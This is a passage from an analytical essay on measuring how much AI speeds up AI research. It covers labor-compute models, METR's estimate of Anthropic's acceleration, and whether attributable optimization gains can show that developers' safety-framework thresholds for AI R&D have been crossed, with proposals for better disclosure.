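If assistants let the same staff do 10% more work and computing stays the same, output rises by a factor of √1.1 = 1.049, or 4.9%. If the pace of AI progress rises in proportion, it also increases by 4.9%. With algorithmic efficiency growing at 3× a year, this matches

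0.0488 × ln(3) / ln(1/0.99) = 5.3

extra 1% cuts in training time every year, each worth about three days of progress.

The square root is an assumption. It gives labor an exponent of 0.5, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

| Exponent on labor | Increase in pace from 10% more labor | Equivalent 1% cuts per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.33 | 3.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 5.3 |
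| 0.7 | 6.9% | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.9 |

An exponent of 0.33 matches the estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. An exponent near zero would suit a laboratory where researchers have far more ideas than they have the computing power to test.

With an exponent of 0.5, the staff would have to do about 1.8% more work, or roughly 45 minutes' worth in a 40-hour week, to match one extra 1% cut a year. Google has published one such cut for Gemini, so even a modest saving in its researchers' time would probably have contributed more.

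For large savings, the form of the formula matters as much as the exponent. Under the square-root formula, four times as much labor doubles research output. If labor and computing were as hard to substitute for each other as AI output and human effort are in Demirer and colleagues' estimate, the first 10% of extra labor would still raise research output by about 4.5%, but quadrupling labor would raise it by only 25%. Nobody has shown that labor and computing are that hard to substitute, but a fourfold gain in staff productivity could plausibly produce either result.

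#### Measuring the total

METR also tried to estimate AI's whole effect on the pace of progress at Anthropic, without dividing it into tasks. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it interviewed Anthropic staff and examined unpublished results. The Argentine newspaper article *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, in Diario Popular, reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. One calculation gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use in research and development, mostly as an assistant to researchers.

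At face value, AI had made progress about 72% faster. At a trend of 3× a year, that speedup would take 79 extra 1% cuts a year, far more than all the published attributable gains combined. This is the strongest evidence so far that such gains are a small part of AI's contribution.

It is also hard to check because, according to Diario Popular, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledges that readers must trust its judgment more than usual. The benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they favor tasks that are easy to verify, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The report also shows that personal estimates of speed are a poor measure of progress. In informal polls in October, some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, while the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as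 before.

### Why the two kinds can't simply be added

Attributable gains and everyday assistance overlap. Engineers use AI assistants to write evaluators and starting programs for searches, so some searches happen only because of everyday assistance. Searches also free engineers for other work, as the search for Gemini's tiling rule did.

Suppose an engineer uses a coding assistant to build an evaluator in two days instead of two weeks, and the search then finds a 1% cut. She includes that cut when she answers a survey question about how much more valuable AI has made her work. If the company adds the 1% from its list of attributable gains to the survey result, it counts the same improvement twice.

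If no saving is counted twice, adding gains of this size together is nearly correct. In the square-root formula, 10% more labor raises research output by 4.88% and 0.7% more computing raises it by 0.35%. These sum to 5.23%, while the combined gain is 5.25%. Counting the same saving twice could cause an error many times larger.

A company could avoid double counting by recording what AI saves instead of which tool saved it. It would count each engineer hour once, as labor, and each chip hour once, as computing. The months saved on the tiling rule would count as labor, and the 1% cut would count as computing. This method wouldn't capture better ideas, which may save neither labor nor computing.

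The boundary between identifiable gains and everyday assistance is also becoming less clear. In Anthropic's speed test on training code, Claude works much as AlphaEvolve does, and an engineer can now ask a coding agent to do the same in an ordinary session. If she merges the faster code without recording the old running time, a gain that could have been attributed to AI is counted only in the company's share of AI-written code.

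### Can one indicate the other?

Outsiders probably can't estimate the value of diffuse assistance from the published list of attributable gains. The evidence suggests that the ratio between the two isn't stable enough for them to multiply the listed gains by a fixed number, such as 20.

In early 2025, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule was saving Google 0.7% of its computing capacity, while the developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI than without it. The people and tools were different, but a gain from one kind of AI use didn't imply a gain from the other. Over the following year or so, Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few percent to more than 80%, while Google's only published cut in Gemini's training time remained the 1% from May 2025. Google may have made other cuts without publishing them, in which case the published record reflects its publication policy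 as much as its technology.

The two kinds of gain also face different limits. Kernel speedups are limited by the chip's maximum speed. Diffuse assistance can spread to new kinds of work, but someone has to direct and check each additional change. A scored search needs much less of this oversight because the evaluator tests thousands of candidates and an engineer reviews only the winner. Better automated review would therefore help diffuse assistance much more than scored search, while a faster evaluator would help scored search more.

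An AI developer could test whether the ratio is stable by publishing the savings in labor and computing for several generations of models, along with the number of failed searches. Outsiders could also follow measures that don't depend on separating the two kinds. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labor. That share should rise if AI systems take over researchers' work in any form. It would also rise if a company bought more chips, so it needs to be read alongside measures of what the AI systems do.

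## Can such gains show that a safety threshold has been crossed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a written policy that sets levels of AI capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. All three include levels for AI R&D, because AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. An attributable gain can prove that AI has contributed to a developer's progress, but it takes much more evidence to show that the contribution has reached one of these levels.

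### What the levels measure

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of AI progress. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. It chose the first meaning in version 3.1, from April. The main changes in version 3.3, from May, concern other parts of the policy.

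Doubling researchers' productivity may not double research output. If output is the square root of the product of labor and computing, doubling productivity without adding computing raises output by only 41%.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI R&D. Signs of that would be an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or several months of producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In May 2026, OpenAI said that this framework remained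 the foundation of its approach.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. One is AI use that makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The other is a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. Version 3.1, from April 2026, merges this risk area with misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgment.

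### What a list of gains can prove

Google's scheduling rule shows that AI has contributed to the company's computing capacity, but every level requires more than that. Google DeepMind's first level requires substantially faster progress, and a one-time recovery of 0.7% of capacity is far too small to meet it.

Several gains together can give a lower bound on AI's contribution, but only if the developer knows what its engineers would have found without AI. Suppose AI searches find 20 changes in a year that each cut training time by 1%, at a company whose algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple. If engineers would have found none of them, AI has raised the pace of algorithmic progress by at least 18%. If engineers would have found 15 of them that year without AI, the lower bound falls to about 5%. A company that has no idea how many its engineers would have found can't put the bound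 above zero. Any developer making this estimate should also subtract the progress it gave up by using staff and chips for the searches.

Anthropic's threshold is even harder to reach this way than the 109 extra cuts a year that would double the pace of algorithmic progress, because it covers progress from all sources, including growth in computing. If training computing grows 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, doubling the combined pace would take

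ln(4.5 × 3) / ln(1/0.99) = 2.603 / 0.01005 = 259

extra 1% cuts a year, or about five a week.

For OpenAI's High level, the engineering time a gain saves is more relevant than the percentage improvement. At a company with 1,000 researchers, an assistant for each would supply 12,000 months of work a year. If each successful search saves three months of expert work, matching that would take 4,000 successful searches a year. Everyday assistance would have to supply nearly all of the 12,000 months.

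The levels for full automation differ from the others because they require a model to run a research program by itself. In the cases that Google has described from its own infrastructure, people chose the problem and built the evaluator, so more gains of that kind, however many, wouldn't show that a model had reached those levels.

A short list of gains can't show that a model is below a level either, because it leaves out diffuse assistance and developers choose what to publish. Tests can also understate what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its levels for models, but Gemini could easily achieve more inside AlphaEvolve than in a test that gives it a few attempts at a kernel.

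### Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't cross the company's threshold. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's capabilities and risks, that the model is far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and that its measurements haven't shown AI doubling the speed of the company's work over a sustained period. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July.

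The summary of the Opus 5.5 finding cites internal measures and outside testing, and mentions no individual optimization. Listing optimizations would have done little to show whether the threshold had been crossed, because the pace of AI progress could double even if no individual gain could be named.

Measures that don't show a doubling haven't ruled one out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the same card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, so a doubling is still possible.

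Anthropic adds that outside testing was consistent with its finding. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the testers. METR had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks. METR was looking for evidence that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research, and says it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any threshold. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. The tests therefore support the finding less firmly than an independent audit would.

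One of the five tasks was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget. This task is the evidence most like an attributable gain, since Opus 5.5 has to make a training program faster. But a good score would show only that Opus 5.5 could find such gains on a very small language model, not that Anthropic had used any.

Earlier findings relied more on opinion. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of entry-level researchers, a threshold in an older version of its policy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that most of the company's tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic said that ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

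### A different answer seven weeks later

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's amended prospectus, which bases this claim on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Anthropic hadn't observed enough acceleration from its current models to say that they met the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it said that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

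Five days before the filing, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models almost twice as fast as before. Part of the difference from earlier estimates comes from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave a speedup of 1.7 times, and that METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that one of these finished training in July, two months before the Opus 5.5 card. If the internal measures in that card left that model out, they probably understated the pace.

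Even METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether AI had doubled the pace. AI's part of the acceleration is a factor of about 1.72. If AI's share is the same across METR's whole confidence interval, that factor ranges from 1.4 to 2.4, which includes 2.

The answer also depends on the comparison period. METR's began in March 2024, whereas version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to 2018–2024. If progress in METR's period was 20% faster than in the policy's, the 1.72 would become 2.06 and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold. If it was 20% slower, the figure would be 1.38. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, as saying that, from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

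### Should a gain trigger a review?

A framework could require a safety review whenever AI-written code saves at least 0.5% of a company's training time or computing capacity. Such gains are the firmest evidence because engineers can check them by putting the old code back. By contrast, outsiders can check very little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because of Anthropic's redactions. A company eager to release a model may also find it easier to explain away a staff survey than a faster kernel.

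The opposing view is that named gains are too narrow, and that a framework that waits for them will react late. Evidence from Anthropic supports this. Its researchers used AI mostly as an assistant, which leaves few specific gains to list. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If a report on the company's overall pace understated the acceleration, a list of faster kernels would probably have understated it more.

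The rule could also trigger a review too early. AlphaEvolve's scheduling heuristic was in production by May 2024, so Google would have had to hold a review then because of a gain equal to a few days of progress. The public learned about the heuristic only a year later.

A framework should let a large gain start a review, but never treat the absence of gains as a reason to delay one. An early review takes some staff time, while a late one could leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The decision about whether the threshold has been crossed has to rest on measures of overall progress.

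### What a useful disclosure would contain

A developer that wanted outsiders to use its gains as evidence would have to publish more than a percentage. The table gives an example entry with invented figures.

| Item | Example | What a reviewer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | AI-written rule for tile sizes in a training kernel, in use since March | What the AI contributed and when the gain began |
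| Baseline | An engineer's rule, last revised two years ago | Whether the AI beat good current practice |
| Measured effect | 1.0% less training time, give or take 0.2 points | How much the gain adds to the pace of progress |
| Human hours | 120 hours, against an estimated 400 without AI | How much labor the search saved |
| Failed attempts | 14 other searches, at 20 staff hours each | What a typical search yields and costs |
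| Counterfactual | Engineers improve this kernel about once a year | How much of the gain counts toward a lower bound |

In this example, the successful search saved 280 hours of work, but the 14 failed attempts used 280 hours, so the company saved no labor overall, though it still has the faster kernel. Google's account of the real tiling rule covers the first three items reasonably well, but it gives only rough figures for the time saved and leaves out failed attempts.

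Developers will object that disclosure helps their competitors. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment. He said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, though he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is persuasive for a new training method, which competitors may be able to copy once they know the idea. It is much weaker for a kernel, because an entry like the one above doesn't reveal how the new rule works. For the more sensitive cases, a developer could show the entries to an outside evaluator and publish only the totals.

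METR has asked developers for broader information. It used interviews and data on training, computing and unreleased models at Anthropic. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it updated answers to a questionnaire that METR had written for a pilot report on frontier risks. METR could add the six items in the table to a similar questionnaire.

Some critics want evaluators to have more power as well as more information. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online forum post, argues that independent bodies should decide whether a company has crossed its thresholds. It points out that in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only risk category without an outside evaluator.

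In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its overall pace, showing how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The company asked other developers to publish the same figures and proposed using them to regulate the pace of development. A sudden improvement in the trend would be a good reason to start a review, and developers can publish the trend without revealing their methods. But reviewers can't tell from perplexity how much of an improvement came from AI, so they would still need entries like the one in the table and evidence on everyday assistance.
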